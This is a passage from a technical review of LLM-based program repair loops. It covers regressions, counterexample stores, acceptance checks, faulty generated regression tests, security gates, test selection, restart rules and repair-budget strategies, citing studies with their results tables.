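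The inner loop also catches invalid expressions, so the ablation removes that check along with the test on stored examples. Invalid output was a serious problem in another of the paper's experiments, which used plain counterexamples without reflection or an inner loop. There, adding instructions about the required syntax and answer format raised success at depth 1 from 14.3% to 71.4%. The full system already included these instructions, so its inner loop should have had fewer syntax errors to fix, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of the two checks.

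A better control would let the model write three full responses per round and compare each with the target, but never tell it which stored examples it had failed. If the inner loop still did better, the feedback about stored examples would be the likely reason. The existing results make it plausible that re-checking helps on simple expressions, but they don't establish how much of the gain comes from protecting earlier fixes.

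### When the prompt keeps every attempt

Many repair loops keep the conversation instead of a separate list of counterexamples, so the prompt fills up with earlier programs. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested this kind of memory. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to ten attempts to repair Python and Java programs from four benchmarks. The prompt contained only a critique in one condition and the full history of refinements in the other.

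Including all earlier counterexamples in the prompt did not measurably raise the overall share of failing programs that the models repaired (p > 0.35), although this result does not rule out an overall effect. On the competition problems from APPS, the hardest benchmark, including them lowered the share by 7.5 percentage points.

Among the programs that never recovered, the model reproduced the same wrong program for ten attempts in about 38% of cases without the history and about 49% with it. The increase is surprising, because a prompt that changes every round should make the model less likely to repeat itself. The model may be copying its earlier attempts. After five identical attempts, the prompt contains five copies of the same wrong program, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. The published summary of the results doesn't test this explanation.

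Recovery depended much more on the task than on the history. The models wrote five initial programs for each task. If at least one of the five passed, the failing ones were 36 times as likely to recover as failing programs on tasks where all five had failed. Having an early success on the task had a correlation of 0.71 with recovery, compared with 0.31 for the share of tests that the failing program had passed. This fits the explanation that later gains shrink because the easy tasks leave the pool. It also limits what better memory could achieve, since many of the remaining tasks may be beyond the model whatever the prompt contains.

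These results are sometimes relevant to accumulation but don't test it, because a failed program and a counterexample give the model different kinds of information. A list of counterexamples for the leap-year function would contain two facts, that 1900 is not a leap year and that 2000 is. Both remain true whatever program the model writes next, and a checker can test any new program on them. A history of attempts would contain version A with its failure on 1900 and version B with its failure on 2000, so it would include the same two facts along with the full text of two wrong programs. To use the history well, the model has to extract the facts and avoid copying the code.

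A rejected program also rules out much less than a counterexample does. Knowing only that version A is wrong excludes just the programs that behave exactly like A, while the counterexample 1900 excludes every program that gets 1900 wrong. The distinction is less clear in the planning loop of Jha and colleagues, where the counterexample is part of a failed plan. Even there, rejecting the faulty opening rules out more plans than rejecting the whole plan does.

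*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) provides some evidence that wrong answers in a prompt can do harm. Its experiments gave GPT-4o different kinds of examples and asked it to find loop invariants.

| Examples in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Correct invariants only | 76% |
| Correct and incorrect invariants | 61% |
| None | 40% |
| Incorrect invariants only | 34% |

The model did slightly worse with only incorrect examples than with no examples. In one case, the correct invariant was that x lies between 1 and 101. The incorrect example in the prompt said that x is at most 11 and y equals 10 − x. GPT-4o answered that x is at most 101 and y is greater than 101 − x, which keeps the irrelevant relation between x and y. The study's explanation is that there are so many possible wrong invariants that ruling out a few gives little guidance towards the right one. The experiment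 used examples chosen in advance, and a model might respond differently to its own failed attempts in a repair loop.

Some record of earlier attempts can still help, as the summary of past changes did in the e-Otter tests. A summary can list failed approaches without reproducing their code, which may reduce copying. The e-Otter task was also different, so the contrast with the ICML results could have other causes.

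### Explanations and the length of the prompt

A loop can also keep the reasons behind the code. A comment that mentions 1900 would explain the century clause in version B of the leap-year function. *OPINE-World* (2026) tested a similar idea in a system that writes a program to model how an unfamiliar game works. Both versions of the system kept their observations and the verifier's feedback, but only one kept the comments and explanations in the program.

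The version with explanations needed 13.8 rounds of program writing on average, compared with 24.2 for the other, a reduction of 43%. There were only five runs of each, and their ranges overlapped, with 10 to 16 rounds for the runs with explanations and 14 to 39 for the others. The result suggests that a model can make better use of the same evidence if it also has the earlier interpretation of that evidence. However, an explanation can be wrong, unlike a counterexample from a sound verifier, and a loop that preserves the explanation could preserve the mistake too.

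Keeping more material in the prompt also costs more. In *LYNX* (2026), a system that writes database queries, the debugging history grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Without compression, it could exceed 40,000 tokens, at which point it quickly became the largest part of the cost. The repair step therefore receives structured diagnoses instead of the raw output from each execution.

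A list of inputs and expected outputs is usually much shorter than a log of programs and error messages, but it can still become long. The strings in the experiments by Liu and colleagues had at most 32 characters. If each took up 20 tokens, the maximum list of 2,758 would need about 55,000 of the 65,536 tokens in the model's context window, leaving little room for an answer. A loop that runs out of space has to shorten the list. Dropping the oldest entries would remove 1900 first, and the model could then return to version A. Merging entries that test the same rule saves space and keeps the requirement, if the merged rule is correct.

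## Rejecting candidates that fail an earlier counterexample

A model may write a program that fails an earlier counterexample even when the prompt lists all of them. An acceptance check can reject such programs. The check runs outside the model, so it restores part of the CEGIS guarantee whether or not the model follows its instructions.

### The acceptance check

The loop keeps a store S of counterexamples and the last accepted version P, which starts out as the model's first program.

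1. The verifier checks P. If it finds no failure, the loop returns P and stops. Otherwise, the loop adds the counterexample to S.
2. The model receives P and the failure, and writes a new candidate Q.
3. The check runs Q on every counterexample in S, old and new.
4. If Q passes them all, Q replaces P and the loop goes back to step 1.
5. If Q fails any of them, the loop discards Q, restores P and asks the model again. After a fixed number of failed tries, it stops and returns P, along with the counterexample that P still fails.

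The loop never removes anything from S and accepts only candidates that pass everything in it. Every version it accepts after storing a counterexample therefore handles that input correctly. Accepted versions also can't form a cycle, for the same reason as in CEGIS. Both guarantees assume that a test always gives the same result for the same program.

In the leap-year example, suppose the loop has accepted version B and the verifier returns the year 2000 as a counterexample. The model deletes the century clause and proposes version A. The check runs A on 1900, rejects A and restores B.

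The next try may not be better. Restoring B recreates the prompt that produced A, so at temperature 0 the model will produce A again unless the prompt is changed. The retry therefore needs either random sampling or new information, such as the fact that the last attempt failed on 1900.

As in CEGIS, the check protects only inputs in S, so it would accept the faulty rule "divisible by 400" until the loop stored a year such as 2024. A loop can protect more inputs by also storing tests that the accepted version already passes. In Agyekum and Santos's Terraform files, checks that had never failed could also regress, and storing passing tests would cover such checks.

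Candidates have to be compared test by test, because a rule that only forbids a lower pass rate would let A replace B, since each gets two of the three years right. The inner loop for regular expressions described earlier is looser still, because it returns the best-scoring try even if that try fails stored examples.

### Eight requests in one conversation

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a check like this most directly in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*. They turned 542 short Python tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests, into eight-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model wrote the function. Over the next seven, they asked it to validate the inputs, accept numbers written as text, add a cache, add a function, turn the code into a class, add logging and usage statistics, and speed up the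 algorithm. Each time, they told it to preserve what earlier turns had established.

The study measures how well models keep existing behaviour working while they extend a program. This problem is related to a repair loop but different, because the turns add requirements and no verifier returns a counterexample between them.

After every turn, Ma and colleagues reran the task's original tests. From the sixth turn, the code was a class, so they changed how the tests called it but kept the same expected results. They ran each of six models, all now old, through every conversation once at temperature 0, producing 26,016 programs. The table shows the average share of original tests passed.

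| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 79.9% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 75.4% | 63.5% | 61.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 62.8% | 49.5% | 66.5% | 57.9% |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5% | 71.3% | 24.7% | 56.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 63.0% | 49.5% | 47.4% | 31.6% |

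Depending on the model, the program passed fewer tests at the end than at the start in 40% to 73% of tasks. Even of the tasks that a model had solved completely in the first turn, 46% to 82% had a program that failed at least one test by the eighth turn, and 2% to 34% had one that failed every test.

For five of the six models, the largest drop came with the request for input validation or the one for text input. Ma and colleagues write that later turns rarely restore lost behaviour, but two models in the table don't fit that claim well. DS-R1-Distill-32B rose from 24.7% to 56.8% between the third and sixth turns, and Qwen3-32B gained 17 points over the same turns.

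Four annotators classified 384 failures, 48 of which were programs that were wrong from the first turn. Of the rest, 64% were conflicts between new and old code, 24% came from forgotten requirements, and the remaining 12% were mostly cases where the code had grown too complex for the model to write out correctly. The most common conflict was validation that rejected inputs the task allows, a mistake the model may make even when it remembers the earlier requirement.

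### Restating requirements compared with checking them

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together, on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. The *Snowball Recap* starts every new request with a line for each earlier change. The *Verification Gate* reruns the original tests after each turn. If the pass rate has fallen and an earlier passing version exists, the model gets one retry, for which it receives that version, the current request and the number of tests its last attempt failed.

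| Model and remedy | Turn 1 | Turn 8 | Change in points | Tasks with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, none | 87.6% | 75.8% | −11.8 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | −11.1 | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | −3.2 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, both | 90.5% | 87.0% | −3.5 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 76.1% | 31.6% | −44.5 | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | −40.3 | 68.3% |
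| Llama-3.1-8B, gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | −28.8 | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 76.1% | 42.3% | −33.8 | 59.4% |

With the gate, DeepSeek-V3 finished at 87.9% instead of 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B at 47.3% instead of 31.6%. About 3.5 points of DeepSeek's gain came before the gate could act, because its first-turn score happened to be higher in that run. The change from first to last turn is a fairer measure, and by that measure the recap barely improved DeepSeek's average, although fewer tasks had a regression. Adding the recap to the gate helped neither model and lowered Llama's score by five points. This is roughly what one would expect if most failures are conflicts rather than lapses of memory.

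The gate is weaker than the algorithm above. It compares pass rates, so a program that fixes one test and breaks another is accepted. If the retry passes fewer tests than the rejected program, the conversation continues with the rejected program, and the next turn only has to match its lower score. This helps explain why more than half of Llama's tasks still had a regression. A strict check would have prevented those regressions but left some of the requested changes undone.

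Two features of the design inflate the gate's measured benefit. First, the gate selects programs using the same tests that later score them, and taking the better of two programs on a set of tests raises the score on those tests even if the second program is no better on average. Second, the original tests don't cover the requested additions, so in most turns a model could return the earlier version unchanged on the retry and keep its full score. An experiment with tests for each new feature, and a plain second attempt as a control, would show how much of the gain is real.

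In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) do test the new features. They gave ten recent coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of real Python projects, with hidden tests for every request. Newer models still cause regressions, with at least one passing test breaking in 22.9% of chains for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for Kimi K3.

They also tried a retry without an acceptance check, so the repair became the new starting point untested. After each failed request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one round to repair its work. The share of chains that ended fully correct rose by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model, but the share with a broken test also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Because a retry is another edit that can break something, the algorithm runs every retry on the whole store.

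The feedback given with a rejection also matters. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about as many failures after being told once which tests failed as they did after three rounds of rejections without that information. Ma and colleagues' gate reported only how many tests had failed.

### Repairs that need a temporary regression

A strict check can reject a useful intermediate version of a program. Suppose the loop stores every test that passes, and the suite for a leap-year function contains 1900, 2000 and 2024. Version A fails only on 1900. The obvious first repair, version B, fixes 1900 but breaks 2000. B needs only one more exception to be correct, but the check rejects it, so the model has to write the full rule in a single step.

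Some evidence suggests that repairs often fail a check along the way and later recover. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the share that ended fully correct was 10 to 15 points higher than the share in which no request had failed and no test had broken. In the Terraform study, over a third of the checks that had stopped passing later passed again. Testing every version against earlier counterexamples would have rejected at least some of these intermediate versions. But the model didn't necessarily need to go through them, and it might have found a direct repair if the loop had rejected them.

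The simplest solution is to apply the check less often. The model can then make several edits, some of which break things, as long as the version it submits passes. Storing only past counterexamples also rejects fewer intermediate versions than storing every passing test. In the example, 2000 has not yet been a counterexample when the model proposes B, so the loop accepts B and stores 2000 afterwards.

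Another option is to accept some regressions on purpose. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) describes simulated annealing, which always accepts an improvement and accepts a worse candidate with probability

P = exp((M(new) − M(old)) / T),

where M is the score and T is a temperature that falls over time (it has nothing to do with the model's sampling temperature). If a candidate loses 2 of 20 tests, M falls by 0.1. The loop accepts it 37% of the time at T = 0.1 and 0.7% of the time at T = 0.02. Annealing eventually finds the best solution if T falls slowly enough, but a repair loop with five or ten rounds is far too short for that result to mean much. A loop that tries it should keep the last fully accepted version to one side.

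Rollback also discards whatever was good in a rejected candidate. *AutoSaddler* (2026), a system that improves the software around an AI agent, instructs the agent to find the lines that caused a regression and revert only those. The result is a new candidate, so it still has to pass the check.

### Stored tests that are wrong

The guarantee is useful only if the stored tests are correct. If a stored test has the wrong expected answer, the check rejects every correct program, however many times the model tries. Polgreen and colleagues discarded old counterexamples partly for this reason.

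A counterexample from a sound specification won't make the check reject a correct candidate. The risk is greatest when a model writes the tests by looking at the code. If the current program, version A, wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, a model asked to write regression tests for it may well record that behavior as correct. The check would then reject version B for getting 1900 right.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and injected small faults that each project's own tests did not catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one, and revised it up to six times. The researchers ran each test on both versions to see which one it supported.

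| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the first row require the faulty behaviour. In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so the default call raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

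Most test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault must fail on the faulty code, so this rule discards or rewrites the tests that would have helped. Among the tests that would be kept, the share that enforce the fault is higher than in the table, at 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

These tests also keep working as a project changes. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each pair of a fault and its test through later changes, and 83% to 91% of the tests still detected the fault at the end. Most of the others stopped doing so because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

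Every test in the experiment came from code with a known fault, so the share of bad tests should be lower in an ordinary project. The rates could also differ with real faults instead of artificial ones, or with a stronger model, which might treat the code as correct less often. But a repair loop works on code that is wrong by definition, so the experiment is closer to repair than to everyday development.

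Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking expected results from the specification or the description of the change, and treating a new test's failure as a possible sign of a bug in the code. An acceptance check could also stop the loop when one stored test has blocked several candidates that pass everything else, and then either ask a person whether the test is right or check it against the specification.

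Cuadron and Gupta found that occasional false alarms do little damage. When they rejected correct work at random one time in ten, the share of chains completed fell by at most two points, and about 98% of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. This result is less reassuring for stored tests, because a wrong test rejects the same correct behaviour every time, whereas a random false alarm goes away on the next try.

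### Damage the checker does not measure

Chen, Bian and colleagues, whose ten-round experiments were described earlier, also built a gate that accepts a new version only if the program passes its tests, a static analyser finds no additional serious vulnerabilities, the change is not too large, and protected pieces of code remain. After too many rejections, the loop returns to the previous version. By the same argument as before, the number of serious vulnerabilities that the analyser can detect never rises.

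Chen, Bian and colleagues ran GPT-5-Nano with several gates and had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before and after, to look for problems that a gate can't detect. The last column counts chains in which the reviewer found more security problems at the end than at the start.

| Protection | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities, by static analysis | Chains with more latent problems, by model review |
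|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Static analysis gate | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Test and static analysis gate | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0.0% | 2.1% |

With the static analysis gate, the first measure fell to zero and the second rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. The analyser did not flag the deletion because the database queries were still written safely.

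The gate may not have caused the rise. The percentages fit 96 chains per row, so the comparison is 12 chains without the gate against 20 with it, and that gap could easily be chance. Combining both gates gave 12.5% again, the same as no protection. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that a clean scan encourages the model to attempt larger rewrites, but the number of changed lines was almost identical with the static analysis gate and without it (71,348 against 71,998). The safer reading is that the gate did not reduce latent problems, even though it produced a perfect score on its own measure.

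Their remedy is to store more than tests. The system searches the code for functions that validate input, check permissions or clean data, and the gate rejects any version that removes one. This reduced latent problems to 2 of 96 chains. The gate can protect only the functions that the search finds, and a simple check that a function still exists would still pass if the model had emptied it.

A gate also has to accept enough changes for the work to get done. With tests, static analysis and the size limit alone, the loop rejected 41.7% of candidates and completed 72.4% of the requested changes. Adding the protected code without any memory of past rejections cut completion to 66.2%. When the system also turned each rejection into a short lesson for later prompts, completion rose to 77.1%, and the share of rejected changes that succeeded on a retry rose from 23.2% to 52.7%. This is the best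 evidence so far that a check works better with some form of accumulation. The recap in Ma and colleagues' study, which gave no improvement over their gate alone, repeated the original requests without describing what had gone wrong.

Asking another model to find the damage that tests miss is unreliable. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code without its hidden tests, seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

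### The cost of rerunning the tests

Replaying the stored counterexamples takes little time for small programs. If each round adds one counterexample and allows three tries, 20 rounds need at most 630 test runs, or about a minute if each takes a tenth of a second. For a large project, running a ten-minute full test suite on each of the 60 tries would take ten hours.

Many repair systems run only some of the tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how the system Agentless records which tests pass, asks a language model which of them relate to the edited code, and rejects any patch that breaks one of those. The survey notes that an irrelevant test can cause a correct patch to be rejected, and that a regression gets through if the model leaves out the test that would catch it. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025)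 presents a method that automatically reduces the suite to a small set of tests relevant to the reported bug. With this method, several repair systems resolved 8.0% to 12.9% more issues.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) selects tests by analysing which code each test depends on. The agent receives a map from source files to tests, with instructions to run the related tests and fix any failures. On 100 real issues with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, the share of previously passing tests that broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling the agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests to run, raised the share to 9.94%.

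Those averages depend on very few tasks. The map reduced the number of broken tests from 562 to 155, and two issues account for 390 of the 407-test drop. In one, the number of broken tests fell from 322 to 12. In the other, the agent broke 80 tests without the map and submitted no patch with it. The number of patches that broke at least one test hardly changed, at 26 of 86 without the map and 25 of 74 with it. Alonso and colleagues' agent could also ignore the results, since nothing outside the model rejected a patch.

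Selecting tests weakens the guarantee, because it covers only the tests that the check runs. A loop can avoid this by running the selected tests on every try and the full store only on a candidate that passes them. The full run still catches any regression that the selected tests miss, so the loop loses time rather than a fix.

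## Edit size, fresh starts and stopping rules

Even with an acceptance check to reject bad candidates, the designer of a repair loop must decide how much of the program the model may rewrite, when it should start over from scratch, and when the loop should stop. Two of the studies described earlier seem to contradict each other on how much to rewrite.

### Small edits compared with whole-file rewrites

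Agyekum and Santos found that when models repaired Terraform files, rounds with a regression changed far more lines than rounds without one. They propose telling the model to make minimal changes, or locking the settings that already pass, but they tested neither. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that single search-and-replace edits to C++ programs did more damage, and led to more cycles, than whole-file rewrites.

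Part of the conflict comes from treating edit format and edit size as the same thing. A model that outputs a whole file can still change only one line, and Wang-Lin and colleagues don't report how many lines changed under either format. Their search-and-replace prompt limited the model to one block of text for one bug, but some small repairs need changes in two distant places. For example, if the model changes a loop to count from 1 instead of 0, it may also have to change a line further down that uses the counter. With one block per round, the program stays broken until the next round, and by then the prompt contains no record of the unfinished change. A minimal edit like those Agyekum and Santos propose could include both lines.

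The feedback also differed. The Terraform models received a list of real errors, so the regressions were side effects of trying to fix them. The C++ models received no test results, so they could edit a program that was already correct, and such an edit can only leave the program correct or break it. A prompt that leads the model to edit more often will therefore break more correct programs, even if the edits are small. The search-and-replace prompt may have had this effect, because it was the only one that asked the model to name a bug.

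The languages also matter. Terraform files consist largely of separate resources, while most lines in a 40-line C++ program depend on one another, so changing one line can break the whole program.

Wang-Lin and colleagues compared two prompts on the same programs, whereas Agyekum and Santos have only a correlation between edit size and regression. A difficult error may require a large edit and also be more likely to lead to a regression. Longer files have more lines to change and more checks that can start failing. In the Terraform runs that used retrieved documentation, the median round changed 32 lines for Mistral and 8 for Gemini, yet neither model had any regressions under the strict count. Small edits could also come with regressions, as at least 46 of the 231 rounds with a strict regression left the two versions more than 85% similar.

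Researchers could test whether minimal edits reduce regressions by giving one model the same failing programs and test reports under four conditions. The model would write either a whole file or any number of search-and-replace blocks, with or without an instruction to make the smallest sufficient change, and would reason equally long in each condition. The results would support minimal edits if the instruction reduced the number of newly failing tests in both formats without reducing the number of repairs. A simpler study could sample many repairs of the same program and compare the large ones with the small ones, which would at least hold the program's difficulty constant.

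### Restricting repairs to the faulty lines

A loop can also limit edits by first working out which lines are wrong. *Counterexample Guided Program Repair Using Zero-Shot Learning and MaxSAT-based Fault Localization* (Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho, 2025) does this for 1,431 incorrect C programs written by students. The paper's tool translates each program and its failing tests into a formula. A MaxSAT solver, which finds values that satisfy as many of the formula's conditions as possible, then identifies a minimal set of statements that could explain the failures. The tool replaces those statements with numbered holes and prompts a language model to complete the program. If the result fails the test suite, the model receives one failing test and tries again.

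In one example, a student's program should print the largest of three numbers, but two of its conditions are wrong. Given 6, 2 and 1, it prints 1. Two models, Granite and CodeGemma, could not repair it within 90 seconds when they had the assignment and the tests. When they also had the lecturer's solution, they copied it. When the two faulty conditions were replaced with holes to fill in, both models repaired the program in a single response.

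Orvalho and colleagues tested six models, all now old, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Every model repaired more programs, with smaller patches, when holes replaced the faulty lines and the prompt included counterexamples than in the other configurations, including one that left the faulty lines in place and marked each with a comment. Removing faulty code may therefore help more than only marking it, perhaps because the model can no longer copy it. The experiment doesn't show that small patches cause fewer regressions, because the method also gives the model an accurate diagnosis.

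Holes don't necessarily protect earlier fixes. In version B of the leap-year function, the condition that gets 2000 wrong also contains the clause that gets 1900 right. A tool that removes the whole condition also removes the earlier fix, and only a test for 1900 can ensure that the model restores it. The model also writes out the complete program, so it could change lines outside the holes. A stricter tool would prevent this by inserting the model's text into the holes itself.

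### The Debugging Decay Index

When repairs stop working, a loop can discard the program and ask for a new one. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a way to choose the moment. They fit an exponential curve to the effectiveness of successive repair attempts,

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where t is the number of attempts and λ is the rate of decline. They then choose a percentage θ of the initial effectiveness that they are willing to lose. Solving for t gives the point at which to restart,

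t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ,

rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11. The curve falls by half after 0.62 attempts and by 80% after 1.44, so the loop restarts after one attempt or two.

Adnan and Kuhn calculated the index for 18 models on HumanEval. The exponential curve fitted 13 of them very well (R² of at least 0.9), one fairly well and three poorly, including a GPT-4 model. They could not fit a curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 93.9% of the tasks at first and all of them within about two attempts. The fits are weaker evidence than they look, because each loop had only five repair attempts and a two-parameter curve will often fit so few declining points well.

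Adnan and Kuhn interpret the decline as a loss of debugging ability, but the same curve would appear if the pool of tasks got harder. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard programs, the repair rate falls even though the model's chance of fixing each program never changes. An exponential with λ = 0.54 fits that example's repair rates over five rounds with an R² above 0.99, and under the formula the restart would come after two or three rounds.

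Adnan and Kuhn define E₀ as the share of tasks that the model solves with its first program, before any debugging. If the fitted curve starts from that value, its first drop partly reflects the difference between writing a program and repairing one, which are different skills.

### Restarting compared with continuing

The restart experiment is more informative than the fit. Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models six attempts at each task, counting the first program. At a chosen point, the loop cleared the conversation and sent only the original problem. The table shows the share of the 164 HumanEval tasks that each model solved.

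| Model | Restart points (50% / 80% decline) | No restart | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 1 / 2 | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 3 / 5 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1 / 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Devstral 24B | 2 / 3 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1 / 2 | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 2 | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
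| Mistral Instruct | 2 / 4 | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 / 3 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 / 4 | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Restarting helped most of the weaker models and made little difference to those already above 90%. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer task with the earlier restart. The largest gain was 16 tasks, for Llama 3.1 8B.

If difficulty alone caused the decline, and a model were as likely to solve a task by repair as from scratch, restarting would not help on average. The gains therefore suggest that a failed program or its conversation can hold the model back, but they don't show that the harm builds up over several rounds. Six of the nine models did better with the earlier restart, which for four of them came after a single repair. Fresh programs may already have been better than repairs in the first round. That would fit the earlier HumanEval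 comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B solved more tasks with five fresh samples than with a repair loop.

The experiment needs two more controls to show that the index itself is useful. One would restart every model after the same number of rounds, and the other would use all six attempts to write programs from scratch. Adnan and Kuhn acknowledge that a restart point applies only to the kind of task used to calculate it.

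This kind of restart discards the counterexamples along with the failed code, so the new program can repeat a mistake the loop has already found. The loop could instead discard the old programs but keep the counterexamples, much as a CEGIS solver does in every round. Adnan and Kuhn did not test this combination.

### Choosing which program to repair next

A loop can keep every program it has produced and choose which one to work on in each round, instead of choosing once between repairing and restarting. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Each program is a machine, and each attempt to repair it is one pull. The loop has to balance repairing the program that looks best so far against repairing others it has hardly tried.

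Their algorithm, REx, estimates the chance that the next repair of a program will succeed. Let h be the share of tests the program passes, N the number of failed repairs from it, and C a constant that sets how much the pass rate matters. REx represents its estimate as the distribution

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N).

In each round, REx draws a random number from every program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The mean of the distribution is (1 + Ch)/(2 + C + N). (The paper prints 2C in the denominator, which doesn't follow from the distribution.) With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with a mean of 0.75. After six failed repairs the mean is 0.5, the same as for an untried program that passes half its tests. REx treats a fresh start as a repair of an empty program, so it can return to the original task at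 any time.

Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4 and other models on competition problems, visual puzzles and loop invariants. They compared it with always repairing the best program, with a breadth-first search and with repairing a fixed number of programs in turn. On the hardest APPS problems, REx needed about half as many model calls as the best earlier method, but it gave no speedup on the introductory ones. With a large budget, it solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives.

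REx would move away from a program that keeps failing, which should help with fixed points. Cycles are harder to handle. In the leap-year example, versions A and B pass the same share of tests, and each new copy of A could enter the pool with no recorded failures. To prevent this, the loop would have to recognise identical programs and count their failures together.

The pass rate is also a rough guide to how close a program is to being correct. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, point out that two programs can have the same pass rate when one has a single local error and the other has several interacting faults. Their system, CodeTriage, prompts the repair model to describe several possible edits before writing any code. A small separate model then takes the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed edit as input, and predicts how many further repairs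 that edit would need.

On 5,001 sets of stored repairs that each contained a fix, CodeTriage tested an average of 11.5 programs before finding one. The best method based on pass rates and search history tested 14.6, and random choice tested 16.5. Without the text of the proposed edits, CodeTriage had to test 22% more programs, so knowing what an edit would change is useful in itself. The advantage was smaller when Sharony and colleagues ran the system with eleven other repair models. With a limit of 16 programs per task, it solved 84.8% of problems, compared with 83.8% for REx.

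*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) gives a reason to leave the choice to the model. Training data often contains failed attempts followed by a solution, so a model that sees its own past attempts may learn to approximate Thompson sampling without a separate algorithm. The evidence for this is indirect, since it shows only that the generated programs stayed diverse over the rounds. In the ICML experiments described earlier, however, models often repeated the same wrong program even with the full history in the prompt, so a loop that needs variety should enforce it.

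### Dividing a budget of ten patches

In *The Art of Repair*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) compared seven fixed ways of dividing a budget of ten patches per bug. They chose ten because earlier research found that developers were unlikely to consider more. The strategies ranged from writing all ten patches at once to writing one in each of ten rounds, with a failing test or compiler error as feedback after each round. The five strategies in between included writing six patches, followed by two rounds of two. Only the first patch in each batch was used for further repair.

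The models were CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without extra training on bug fixes. The best strategy depended on that training. On 217 real Java bugs from the Defects4J benchmark, Llama 3.1 without extra training found passing patches for 28 bugs when it wrote ten patches at once and for 74 when it wrote two in each of five rounds. A version of DeepSeek-Coder with extra training did better with ten at once, finding passing patches for 97 bugs, compared with 63 over five rounds. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the models overspecialised and less able to use feedback. More rounds did not make up for the missing training, since a version of Llama 3.1 trained on 1,000 examples found passing patches for 96 bugs when it wrote ten at once.

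The researchers generated the ten simultaneous patches with beam search, which returns the model's highest-ranked outputs without random sampling, so the patches were not independent attempts. For the ordinary models, the later patches in a batch almost never added a solution. This made the batch a weak baseline for repair over several rounds, and ten random samples might have narrowed the gap. On the simpler HumanEval-Java benchmark, the ordinary models got their best average results from three rounds with several patches each, not from the longest loops.

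### When to stop

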